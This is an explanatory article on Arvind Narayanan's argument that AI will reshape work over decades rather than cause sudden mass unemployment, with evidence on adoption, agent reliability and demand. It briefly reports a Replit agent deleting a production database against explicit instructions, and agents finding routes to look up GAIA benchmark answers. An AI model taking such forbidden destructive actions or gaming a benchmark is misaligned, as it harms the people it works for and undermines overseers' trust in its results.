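# Arvind Narayanan's views on AI, automation and the labor market

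## Narayanan's position on AI and jobs

Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, where he directs the Center for Information Technology Policy. Since April 2025 he has argued, mostly in essays with the Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, that AI will transform work over decades and not cause sudden mass unemployment.

Narayanan came to the subject of work through his Princeton team's evaluations of AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks of many steps largely on their own. He is not a labor economist, and the biography on the conference page for his July 2026 keynote covers online tracking, cryptocurrency and the cultural stereotypes that machine learning picks up. In the keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said the public tends to read rising test scores as a sign that agents are about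 to take everyone's job. His team tries to measure what else has to be true before an organization can put an agent to use.

OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of test takers on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this showed very little about whether it could practice law, since the exam mostly rewards recall and much of what lawyers do is harder to grade. They made the point in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025 and that Narayanan has been building on since.

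The example depends on a distinction between tasks and jobs. A task is one piece of work, such as writing a function or reading a scan, while a job is a paid role that combines tasks with judgment, coordination and responsibility for results. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow an illustration from Karen Levy, who has studied truckers. Besides driving, truckers inspect the vehicle twice a day, keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, load and unload, and deal with paperwork. Software that drives on the highway takes over one task, and Levy expects the others to be much harder to automate. The distinction alone doesn't show whether a trucking company would still pay a person to do only those other tasks.

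### What he claims

Narayanan stated his position most exactly in his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on July 9, 2026. He called AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. He expects the jobs of the future to be radically different from today's, and the change to take decades. He said no milestone a company reaches in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He thinks most of the obstacles that keep AI from transforming the economy are outside the laboratory, in regulation, the unwritten knowledge of professions and the way firms organize themselves.

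Narayanan's claim is about how suddenly jobs could disappear, and he does not promise that nobody will lose theirs. He also said the framework holds unless some discontinuity makes the future unlike the past. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This condition is in slight tension with his later assurance that "there's no world in which" a decision in an AI company's laboratory puts everybody out of work. He reconciles the two by saying that self-improving AI would speed up progress in the models but leave the outside obstacles in place.

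### Why "normal" does not mean minor

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it is transformative but controllable, and that its effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it. Electricity and the internet are also normal in this sense. They contrast this view with one of AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor intend the phrase "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Employment figures can count against the prediction, but they can't refute the prescription, because it is advice about what societies ought to do.

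The word "normal" has drawn criticism from the start. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, was deeply sympathetic to the argument but worried about the word. By September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had partly conceded the point. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world, though it would not have signaled their disagreement with the superintelligence view. In the keynote, Narayanan told the audience more bluntly that by "normal" he did not mean a hammer or a toothbrush.

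The journalist Derek Thompson gives the clearest reading of what "normal" means for jobs. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) writes that a new technology normally displaces some jobs and creates others, with pain in the short run and growth in the long run. His example is the internal combustion engine's effect on farm employment, which was a major change in the history of work.

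Some readers also mistake the thesis for a bet that AI progress will stall. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 to widespread disappointment. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because, as they write in the guide, they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. On that view, neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis.

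### How the argument developed

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay discusses work in three of its four parts. In Part I, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades to arrive, because firms have to reorganize around a new technology before they benefit from it, as they did with electricity. They also argue there that the price of something tends to fall once a machine can do it, and that people then turn to whatever machines can't yet do. They therefore do not think human labor would become superfluous, even if AI could one day perform every task that people perform today.

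In Part II of "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that in a world with advanced AI, a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems (monitoring them, auditing them and stepping in when something goes wrong) and specifying precisely what they should do. They compare this to factories, where manual labor gradually gave way to programming robots, watching assembly lines and checking quality. They expect market forces to drive most of the change, since poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. This is the most speculative part of their case, and they don't estimate how many people will be needed for this work.

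Part III of "AI as Normal Technology" lists "massive job losses in specific occupations" among AI's risks, along with worsening labor conditions and rising inequality. This is evidence against reading Narayanan as saying that jobs are safe.

Later in 2025 Narayanan presented the essay *AI as Normal Technology* at a World Bank development conference. He began with a model that economists commonly use, in which jobs are bundles of tasks, AI automates tasks rather than jobs, and new tasks for people can offset the automated ones. He then questioned the model, using radiology as an example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, yet forecasters now project growth in the profession for decades. Narayanan found no identified capability at which radiologists beat AI that would explain this, and suggested that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.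 If so, the number of automatable tasks is a poor guide to how many jobs will disappear.

In the talk, Narayanan also predicted that "most tasks in the future" would relate to AI control, a stronger claim than the essay's, which was that "an increasing percentage" of work would. He summarized the effect on labor as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." He compared AI's likely effects with those of the internet, which now mediates most knowledge work. By his account, the internet destroyed some professions and helped workers in the vast majority of jobs, with only small effects on productivity.

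The September 2025 guide added little about work, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. At the time, they thought the field was nowhere close to it.

The case had relied heavily on history until June 2026, when Narayanan and Kapoor published *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, about a profession that AI was already changing. They chose software engineering because AI is most capable there and workers have adopted it exceptionally fast. They concluded that there was enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI capabilities cross some threshold. They also proposed an answer to the puzzle about radiologists, at least for knowledge work: AI compresses the middle of a job, where the work is done, much more than it compresses deciding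 what to do beforehand or delivering the result afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor then argued that software has very few regulatory barriers, so if engineers have kept their jobs, most other professions should be even better protected. This is reasonable with respect to regulation, but professions differ in other ways, notably in how much more customers would buy if prices fell, and software may be unusually well placed there. The essay is also less optimistic than its title. Narayanan and Kapoor described themselves as cautiously optimistic about overall demand, and planned a sequel on why individual engineers might still have a difficult time.

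Narayanan gave the keynote alone a month later, to an audience full of people whose work AI was already changing. He compared the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the heavy lifting. He expected effort in many fields to move from building things to evaluating them, much as sailors stopped rowing and took up navigation. He also said that people who believe AI will replace everything within a few years may sensibly try to get rich first, but if AI amplifies people instead, they will have wasted perhaps the best time in history to build skills.

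In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor named translators and copywriters among the few occupations that had already suffered substantial job losses. In the later keynote, Narayanan instead cited translation as a striking case of resilience, with employment more or less stable even though AI had come close to human quality almost a decade earlier. He did not mention the earlier claim. Translators are a small group, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about using a single occupation as evidence for either side of the debate.

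On November 10, 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). The non-profit research group plans to study labor market disruption, among other things. Recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay discussed only briefly, is now at the top of the research agenda. In the group's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

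The founders place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to keep existing professions as they are. They think analysis should start with the obstacles to adoption, and that some of those obstacles should be removed. For instance, they criticize bans on AI legal advice. This is in tension with the reassurance given in June, because if regulation helps protect most professions, a group that succeeds in reforming it will also remove some of that protection.

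### The forecast on the other side

The best-known version of the view Narayanan opposes comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He has since repeated the forecast in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quotes Amodei as ready to "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses.

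Amodei responds directly to arguments from history. He points out that earlier technologies improved over decades, hit particular sectors and left people obvious things to do, such as feeding and running the machines. He argues that AI has improved within a few years, threatens junior staff in many fields at once and is quickly losing its weaknesses.

Narayanan's and Amodei's views are partly compatible. Narayanan allows for massive losses in particular occupations, and Amodei's number covers only entry-level office work. They disagree about how quickly the losses will come, how widespread they will be and whether better models are enough to cause them. The five years in Amodei's forecast end in May 2030, so stable employment figures in 2026 would not refute it. Narayanan's forecast is measured in decades, which makes it even harder to disprove early.

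Tawil sorts the wider debate into three camps by how soon they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably and how many new jobs they expect to appear.

| Camp | AI does many work tasks reliably | Creation of new jobs | Members named by Tawil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak | Dario Amodei, Anton Korinek, Sam Altman, Mustafa Suleyman |
| Patient | In more than 10 years | Moderate, as workers move toward supervising AI | Narayanan, Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu |
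| Excited | Views vary | Strong | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan, David Autor |

Every row includes an economist (Korinek, Acemoglu and Autor), so this is not a dispute between AI executives and economists. Autor is only conditionally among the excited, because he considers large-scale job creation possible but not assured, while the venture capitalists Andreessen and Tan expect markets to deliver it.

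Narayanan predicts that people will move into overseeing AI. Those alarmed about job losses reply that this work may employ fewer people than AI displaces. In Tawil's example, a shop replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. The shop now has the oversight work Narayanan predicts, but three of the four jobs are gone. Employment then depends on demand growing, in the same shop or elsewhere, and the alarmed doubt it will grow fast enough.

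Narayanan fits the patient camp on timing, as do many economists. Tawil cites a survey in which academic economists on average expected AI to improve significantly by 2030 without dramatically different economic results. Narayanan fits the camp less well on the eventual size of the change. The camp also includes Acemoglu, who sees no support in theory or data for forecasts of extraordinary productivity gains soon, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that their expectations for labor seemed to be "at the more aggressive end" of the range among economists who study the question. STABL also calls for dramatic institutional change, which does not sound much like the "wait and see" policy that Tawil attributes to the camp.

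Narayanan's position differs most from Tawil's account of the patient view on capability. Tawil begins with what AI can't do, and cites a test of freelance projects in which the best system, as of March 2026, matched human work about 4 percent of the time. The next model could make that kind of evidence out of date. Narayanan's argument mostly doesn't depend on it. The exception is unreliability, which he counts among the main obstacles to automation. He insists that the next model release won't remove it, but of all the obstacles on his list, it is the one that better models could most plausibly fix.

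## Why he expects AI adoption to take decades

Narayanan argues that AI changes an economy in four stages, and that better models are only the first. He and Kapoor adapted the stages from the standard theory of how innovations spread, which separates inventing a technology, turning it into products and getting people to use them. He illustrated the stages in *What will be left for us to work on?* with coding agents, programs that write, run and correct software on instruction.

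In the first stage, researchers improve AI's methods and capabilities, so that language models write better code, for example. In the second, companies turn those capabilities into products. Language models became useful in programmers' daily work only after companies built coding agents. The third stage is early adoption, when people find out what the products are good for. Many programmers began with "vibe coding", which means describing a program and accepting the result without much inspection. They learned that this is a poor way to build software customers depend on, and moved to more careful methods. The fourth stage is adaptation, in which people reorganize firms, jobs and laws around the technology. Narayanan thinks this takes decades. In July 2026 he said it had not really started, even in software engineering.

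He could only speculate about what adaptation would look like. If agents someday write ten-million-line programs that aren't full of bugs and security holes, billions of people will have less reason to share one program, and each team could have its own. Businesses might then write their own software, and he wondered whether anyone would still need software companies. By that standard, a programmer who makes the same kind of product for the same kind of company, only faster, is still in the third stage.

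In his World Bank talk, Narayanan listed what slows each stage down. Researchers herd toward the same ideas, which slows progress in capabilities. Products that look capable prove unreliable in ordinary use. Users need time to learn, and have to be careful where mistakes are dangerous. Adaptation has to wait for changes in organizations, laws and norms. He also matched each stage with its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure only capabilities, while trials measure how much a product helps its users, surveys measure adoption, and economic statistics measure adaptation.

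Adaptation is also the hardest stage to predict, because it often requires many people to act together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the enormous cost of not modernizing is now apparent.

Nothing in the four stages themselves determines how long they last. The estimate of decades comes from history, and mostly from electricity.

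### Electricity and the internet

Narayanan thinks predictions that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for employees repeat a mistake factory owners made with electricity. Before electricity, a factory had one huge steam engine, and gears and belts carried its power to the machines around the building. When electric power arrived, owners replaced the steam equipment and left the rest of the factory as it was. They expected this to be much more efficient, but Narayanan says it didn't work. It took 40 years to develop an approach that did. Electric power could be supplied wherever it was needed, so owners could lay out the whole factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers, and governments had to write new labor laws.

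*The Installation Trap*, by janbeger, gives figures for American factories. Electric motors supplied 5 percent of mechanical drive power in 1899, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. During the first twenty years, growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used, barely changed. After 1919, productivity grew by 5.3 percent a year, which compounds to about two-thirds over a decade. This is good evidence for a long delay but weaker evidence for gradual change, and a decade of rapid change after a long wait could still be very hard on workers.

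Steam was also slow to produce gains. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830. One reason was that steam required reorganization, such as moving workers into factories. Another was that the industries using steam were at first too small a part of the economy for their gains to affect the total. The second reason may not apply to AI, since people in most occupations already use it to some extent.

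Narayanan's other comparison is the internet, which also took a few decades to reshape knowledge work. He noted that when the internet was new, the idea that most knowledge work would depend on it would have sounded crazy. His factory example ends with a surge in productivity, but his account of the internet doesn't include one. The two comparisons therefore imply similar timing but differ on how large the effect on work will eventually be. His claim that AI is on the scale of the industrial revolution fits the factory comparison better.

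Analogies like these can refute the assumption that a powerful technology must transform work quickly, but they can't show that AI will take as long. An AI system might suggest a better factory floor plan, which an electric motor couldn't do. Factory owners also had to buy machinery and rebuild, while a company can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor call their framework a "historically grounded default", which seems about right, since it is a reasonable starting point that direct evidence about AI should be able to change.

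### Reliability

Narayanan's most direct evidence is about the second stage, where capabilities become products. People in many occupations use AI for much less than it can apparently do. He wondered whether they were just slow, or whether they knew something about its practical limits that AI companies didn't. In an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, unreliability was the most commonly cited concern.

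*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure agents' reliability on four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task, and robust if it still works when a tool fails or someone words the request differently. It is predictable if its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it succeeded, and safe if it rarely breaks rules and causes little damage when it does.

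An agent's average success rate can mislead because it doesn't measure consistency. An agent with 70 percent accuracy may succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks and fail every time on the rest. A company can then find out which tasks the agent does well, hand those over and keep people on the others. Or the agent may have a 30 percent chance of failing at any task on any day. Someone then has to check everything, and the company can't safely hand over any of it. Narayanan said that none of the agent benchmarks his team looked into distinguishes between these two cases.

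The team's consistency score distinguishes the two agents. For each task, the team takes the share of runs that succeed, p, and calculates (2p − 1)², then averages the results over all tasks. The agent with fixed strengths and weaknesses scores 1, because p is always 1 or 0. The agent that fails at random in 30 percent of runs scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16. It would complete five runs of the same task without a failure only about 17 percent of the time.

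The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which tests general-purpose assistants on work such as browsing the web and handling files. They also used 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service, keeping only those that earlier researchers had found free of errors. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

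Narayanan said in the keynote that over about 24 months, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most agents handled broken tools well, while many did worse when the team reworded a request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong. They also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

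Gains in reliability lag gains in accuracy by less than the raw scores suggest, because reliability scores start higher and have less room to rise. In the latest results from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeds 17 percent of the time but still scores 0.69 out of 1 for reliability, partly because an agent that always fails counts as consistent. The most reliable agent scores 0.87 and succeeds 75 percent of the time. Its distance from a perfect score is about 58 percent smaller than the least accurate agent's for reliability and 70 percent smaller for accuracy.

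The newest models on the tracker, which include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones and slightly more reliable at customer service. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The team also corrected a formula that had given a consistency score of zero to any task without perfectly uniform results, and closed three routes by which agents could look up GAIA's answers. The tracker has no results for the more capable models released since, so it doesn't show how reliable agents are in late 2026. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, 2026), a separate study of 10 models on long tasks, also called for evaluators to measure reliability alongside capability.

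In *New Paper*, a post about the first version of their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explained how they might be wrong. If the trend they found continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90 to 99 percent will be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9. They also think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue. They have tested neither expectation. If the trend did continue in a straight line, reliability would stop being a barrier around 2029, and the forecast of decades would depend on the other obstacles.

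Narayanan concludes, as a rule of thumb, that an agent can for now have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or be automated, meaning that nobody checks the result before it takes effect. A coding agent is general-purpose and does high-stakes work, but a programmer reviews its output. Payroll software does high-stakes work without review, but it does only one job. A general-purpose agent can run without review where mistakes do little harm, such as in sorting old photographs.

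Companies do sometimes try for all three. For example, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. So the rule describes what works, not what firms will attempt. It is also imprecise, since Narayanan doesn't say how high the stakes have to be. But it explains why he expects AI, for now, to work alongside people more often than it replaces them.

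### Has AI already spread faster than earlier technologies?

The surveys in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* seem to contradict the idea that adoption is slow. By late 2024, 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. Workers adopted it faster than the personal computer, and people overall adopted it faster than either the PC or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product.

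Narayanan and Kapoor had answered an earlier version of this comparison in their 2025 essay. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response by oliviahelens, quotes the passage. They argued that PCs were expensive, while trying a chatbot costs little or nothing, and that the comparison counts users but ignores how many hours they spend. Depending on the measure, they wrote, people may have adopted generative AI much more slowly than PCs. In the World Bank talk, Narayanan said that 40 percent of American adults might be using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

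In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor use an example from ChatGPT to show that access isn't the same as use. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use of these models then rose dramatically when OpenAI made GPT-5 switch between models automatically. The example therefore supports their case less well than they intended, since the rise suggests that a change to a product can sometimes remove a barrier very quickly.

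Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why AI adoption feels faster than they think it is. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while prices fell and more websites appeared. AI companies release new capabilities to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

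Newer surveys show more people using AI, and using it somewhat more. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 54.6 percent of adults under 65 used it, up 10 percentage points in a year. Dror Poleg, who follows the same economists' data, reports that nearly four in ten employed adults had used it for work in the previous week by the second quarter of 2026, compared with roughly three in ten in late 2024. The shares of work hours that AI assists and saves are also rising, steadily according to the FRED Blog and slowly according to Poleg, though the time savings are workers' own estimates.

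AI use is still shallow in most jobs. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. That share reaches half in only 40 percent of occupations and for less than 3 percent of job tasks. Businesses seem to be further behind than their employees. HRO Today's *AI adoption fast and furious or slow and steady* cites Census figures from May 2026, when fewer than 20 percent of American businesses reported using AI in a two-week period, a share that had not changed in six months. The four-stage model predicts that individuals will try a tool before their employers reorganize around it.

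AI has spread widely and quickly, as the critics say, but most people don't use it for much of their work, as Narayanan says. Hours of use may become a worse measure of adoption, however, because an agent, unlike a PC, can work for a long time after a one-minute instruction. If people delegate more to agents, their hours of use could stay low while AI does a growing share of the work.

### Could self-improving AI remove the barriers?

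Narayanan says recursive self-improvement is the development that could break his framework. In the keynote, he began by asking what a company would mean if it claimed to have achieved it. It might mean that its AI system tries many small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which he dismissed as a glorified version of something researchers have done for years. Or it might mean that the company has replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of AI researchers around the world. He expects near-term self-improvement to help mostly with things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and not with creativity. This part of his argument depends on what models can't do yet, so new results could undermine it.

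His main reply is that many obstacles are outside the laboratory. Companies have to connect AI to their existing systems. Doctors and lawyers learn much of what they know through practice, and someone has to make this tacit knowledge available to the models. Regulations prohibit some productive uses of AI, often for good reasons. Testing a new medical treatment often takes thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, however quickly someone designs it. Narayanan even agrees that artificial general intelligence is already here, in the limited sense that today's models could transform the economy once people have dealt with these obstacles. He thinks that might take a couple of decades even if the models stopped improving.

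Daniel Kokotajlo, who has debated Narayanan, co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. He and others reply that very capable AI could itself speed up adoption. This is most plausible for integration, since connecting systems is largely programming. An AI system that observed professionals at work might also pick up much of their tacit knowledge, and it could help managers plan how to reorganize a company. New companies could organize around AI from the start and take customers from slower ones, so adoption wouldn't depend on old firms changing.

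Better AI is less likely to shorten delays that are biological or political. It might design a trial well and recruit patients quickly, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether the treatment worked. Legislators and regulators can also refuse to hurry, and Narayanan wants them to. He considers a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people dystopian, even if the AI behaves well. His forecast is therefore partly a hope about what governments will do, and competition between companies or countries could push governments to allow faster adoption.

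In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting AI progress up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but they say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. They take this as a sign that capabilities are easier to forecast than their consequences. The difficulty of forecasting consequences is also a reason for caution about their own prediction that those consequences will come slowly. They have made that prediction hard to check, because they say 2027 will be much like 2025 and decline to describe 2035 or 2045.

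If AI can speed up its own adoption, the effect should appear first in software. Programmers already use agents heavily, face few regulations, and don't have to wait for clinical trials. In medicine, even a far more capable system would still need trials in patients and regulatory approval.

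## Why automating tasks need not eliminate jobs

If a job is a bundle of tasks, as economists commonly assume, a worker who loses some tasks to a machine can spend more time on the others, so the job may survive or even grow. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used data from 2010 to 2023 to measure how exposed workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning. Demand for labor fell in the more exposed tasks. High average exposure also lowered demand for an occupation as a whole, but when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers could shift their effort to other tasks, which offset some of the loss.

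Suppose two occupations each consist of five equal tasks, and AI can do a fifth of the work in each. In the first, it does all of one task, so workers can turn to the other four. In the second, it does a fifth of every task, so workers have no obvious task to move to. Workers in the first occupation should do better, even though average exposure to AI is the same in both.

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) give an example of each extreme. Automatic telephone switching displaced operators and sharply reduced demand for them. A tool that filled in academic economists' expense reports would free them for other work, and might even increase demand for economists.

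Hampole and colleagues found that AI had only modest effects on overall employment, because firms that adopted it became more productive and needed more labor. But their data end in 2023, before coding agents. A general-purpose agent that improved on most of an occupation's tasks would raise the occupation's average exposure to AI and spread that exposure more evenly across tasks. In their model, both changes are bad for workers.

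In his World Bank talk, Narayanan went further than this model and suggested that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If he is right, a hospital might still need a radiologist even if software could do everything on the radiologist's task list. But the growth of radiology doesn't establish this. In his later keynote, he gave a simpler explanation for that growth, saying that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and that people want more of a service when it gets faster and cheaper. That could be true even if the job were only a bundle of tasks.

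### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor use their decide-execute-deliver model to explain more specifically what is left of a job. In software, deciding means working out what customers need, specifying it and planning the work. Executing means design and coding. Delivering includes testing, fitting the software into customers' systems, maintaining it and answering for the result. Engineers switch back and forth between these layers, which Narayanan and Kapoor picture as a sandwich. The two argue that AI mainly compresses the middle layer, execution, because deciding and delivering require people to understand the code, the business and its surroundings in depth.

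They cite a 2019 paper that found developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, depending on the study. In the keynote, Narayanan estimated that execution was "maybe one-third" of the work. The range matters a good deal because automating coding would be a convenience at the low end but could halve a team at the high end.

The model has a long history in software. Forty years ago the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued that better tools, AI included, would remove the difficulties caused by clumsy technology but not the difficulty of specifying exactly what a program should do. US employment statistics have also counted programmers, who mostly execute, separately from software engineers, who handle more of the whole process. Programming jobs have been shrinking in number and pay much less than software engineering jobs. So people whose jobs consist mainly of the middle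 layer have little reason to be reassured by the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that far more code leads to only slightly more software. The best evidence comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer increased the amount of code by 741 percent, or about eightfold, but releases of finished versions rose by only 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor pair the eightfold increase with a 30 percent rise in releases, but the 30 percent is the combined effect of three generations of tools, which together multiplied the code by about 17. Their point holds with either figure for releases.

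Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between the output of one stage of production and the human effort needed at the next. Any value below 1 means that more of one input is of limited use without more of the other. In their fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if people did no more of the later work.

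Agents beat that figure because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. Demirer and colleagues therefore think the gap may narrow as AI tools take on more of these stages. This poses a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better models alone won't overcome the resistance of the outer layers. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks", which people have to finish because AI isn't good at them. AI may soon be able to do those tasks too.

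The study has other limits. Its data on people adopting AI tools end in December 2025, it doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, and a count of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite evidence that developers throw away much of what agents write. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of open-source developers working with coding agents. In the first version, from April 2026, only 44 percent of the agents' code survived into what developers committed (saved to the project). The September version raised that figure to 59 percent. It also reported that when agents wrote nearly all the code, it introduced 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as human code, compared with the nine times Narayanan and Kapoor had quoted.

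Some of this improvement may come from a different mix of users, since the number of projects more than tripled. The developers are also volunteers working on public code, and the data leaves out sessions they abandoned completely, which probably makes agents look better than they are. Even so, one of the essay's main statistics was out of date within months. Other results still support the model. Developers interrupted or corrected the agent on about half of their prompts, and they asked for help understanding existing code more often than they asked for new code.

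### When cheaper work leads to more work

Even if people keep two of the three layers, each product will need fewer hours of human work. Employment then depends on how much more customers buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent.

As an illustration that is not Narayanan's own, suppose a software release takes 90 hours of work, 30 in each of three layers, one of which is execution. If AI makes execution ten times faster, the release takes 63 hours. If execution becomes instant, it still takes 60, only three fewer. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect little further disruption from agents that write code perfectly.

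If the price falls in proportion to the hours, to 70 percent of its original level, and the elasticity is *e*, customers buy 0.7^(−e) times as many releases. Each release takes 0.7 times as many hours as before, so total employment is 0.7^(1−e) times its original level.

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in releases | Change in total human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +20% | −16% |
| 1 | +43% | No change |
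| 2 | +104% | +43% |

If AI takes over all three layers, each release takes no human hours, so total human hours are zero however elastic demand is. Cheaper software therefore creates jobs only if demand is elastic and people keep doing part of the work. Optimists often cite Jevons' paradox, the observation that people can use more of a resource when they use it more efficiently, but the paradox concerns only demand.

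Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is highly elastic. They say the amount of software has grown a millionfold, and American programmer employment has gone from almost nothing around 1950 to millions. But Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, while total use of newly launched apps did not increase. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that consumer apps compete for a limited amount of attention, and that business software has much more room to grow. That is plausible, but the GitHub study doesn't test it.

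Narayanan's examples from other occupations give his argument mixed support. He says cash machines made it cheap for banks to open more branches, so the number of tellers grew. That was true for decades, but American teller employment has since fallen by more than a third from its peak in the late 2000s, as customers moved to online and mobile banking and banks closed branches. Tellers are therefore better evidence that job losses can be delayed for a long time than that the jobs will last. Cash machines had only taken over a task within the branch, but banking by phone gave customers less reason to visit a branch at all. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this kind of loss elsewhere in their essay, where they note that automation eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator, but that new technology made others obsolete, such as telegraph operator.

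Radiology is a stronger case, because employment has grown while the profession has used AI. But an aging population would also need more scans, so it is unclear how much of that growth, if any, came from lower prices. Translation is closer to the middle row of the table. Narayanan points to its stable employment, which would result if the extra demand roughly matched the time saved. Headcounts also leave out pay, and translators could keep their jobs while earning less per page.

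Narayanan and Kapoor give farming as a counterexample. Agriculture employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. People can only eat so much, so cheaper food did not create enough extra demand to keep farmworkers employed. Most occupations probably fall between farming and software, and the essay gives no demand elasticities for them.

### Will people keep deciding and delivering?

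In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) disputes the other half of the argument. theahura assumes that AI can do everything better than people and that it will end up with any job it does better. On these assumptions, AI will also take any new jobs that cheaper production creates. theahura therefore thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can reach the full range of human ability.

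That conclusion is premature because it takes the other premise for granted. A better system may cost more, and the law may require a person to do the work or be responsible for it. But the argument does show a weakness in examples from history, since a cash machine could not do the new jobs in the bank's extra branches.

The software developer Laurie Voss (2026) makes a more moderate prediction in *We are all Product Engineers now*. Voss expects agents to take over reviewing, maintaining and shipping code, which would remove most of the delivery layer. Voss thinks deciding what to build is the most durable part of the job, and also expects practically unlimited demand for software. In the invented example, each release would still require 30 human hours. Employment would triple at a demand elasticity of 2 and fall by 42 percent at 0.5. Losing the delivery layer would not by itself eliminate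 the profession, but employment would depend more on demand.

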